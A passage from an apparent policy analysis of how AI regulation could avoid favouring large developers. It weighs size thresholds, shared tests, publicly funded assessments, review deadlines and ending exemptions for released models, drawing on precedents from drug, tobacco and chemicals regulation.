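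The most direct study of industry influence on AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 policy experts. Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, for example by drawing attention to some risks and away from others, and 13 described lobbying and other advocacy. The interviews show that experts think industry influence is common, but they can't establish how much it changed any law or whether it helped large developers at the expense of small ones.

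### Making the burden less exclusive

The available remedies address different barriers, so a regulator would probably need several of them.

| Remedy | Barrier it lowers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Fixed costs for small firms | A small developer's model may also be dangerous |
| Shared data and tests | Privileged data, repeated testing | Results for one model may not apply to another |
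| Publicly funded testing | Fixed costs | Limited staff and equipment |
| Deadlines | Waiting time | Reviewers may rush or miss them |
| Applying the rule to released models | The exemption for older products | Many applications may arrive at once |

Thresholds are easy to administer, but companies may stay small to avoid crossing them. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, companies just below that size are less likely to innovate. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just under a threshold. It would help to require a short set of tests for every model above a low threshold, and a full assessment only for those that score high enough to cause concern.

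The best evidence for sharing data comes from generic drugs. Since 1984, American manufacturers have been able to copy a drug whose patent has expired without repeating the original trials, if they show that their version is chemically equivalent and acts the same way in the body. The inventor keeps exclusive use of its trial data for up to five years. Danzon and Keuffel report that generics grew from 19% of prescriptions in 1984 to 80% in 2011, although laws that let pharmacists substitute them for brand-name drugs also contributed.

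Two AI models are rarely as alike as two copies of a pill, but developers could still share test questions, known attacks and reports of misuse. A company that adapts a model could also rely on the original developer's evidence for whatever it left unchanged. The test questions would need some protection, because a developer that trained its model on them would learn little from the score.

The government could also pay for the tests. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for it. At $20 million each, that would fund five full assessments a year. So few companies train frontier models that five would make a difference, particularly if the largest companies paid for their own tests and left the public money for small developers and universities.

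Review deadlines worked for drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and meet target dates. The median review time for a high-priority drug fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. A study by Mary Olson, which Danzon and Keuffel describe, found that large firms' advantage in review times disappeared after the change. Olson later linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects, but even on pessimistic assumptions these side effects cancelled only about 8% of the health benefit.

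A deadline alone achieves much less. The tobacco law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. Altria alleges in *Complaint Altria v. FDA Case* (2026) that the agency has never met this limit, and Burr cites a GAO finding that reviews took 507 days on average between 2018 and 2025. Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since the FDA has collected more than $10 billion in tobacco fees, according to Burr. The backlog probably got worse because applications were free and manufacturers had to learn the standard from refusals. The agency has since worked faster in a trial programme for nicotine pouches, making its first decisions three months after scientific review began. Stern's evidence suggests that publishing clear requirements early would have helped small firms as much as a deadline.

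Applying the rule to models already released would remove the advantage of entering the market first. That advantage matters less for AI than for cigarettes or chemicals, because developers replace their models within months and older ones are usually less capable. Exempting older models is more valuable to their developers under rules like the European code of practice, which let a developer compare a new model with an exempt one. Ending the exemption for all models on one day could repeat the FDA's experience with e-cigarettes, when the agency received millions of applications at once. The EU avoided this with chemicals by setting later deadlines for smaller volumes. An AI regulator could start with the most capable models and give small developers more time.
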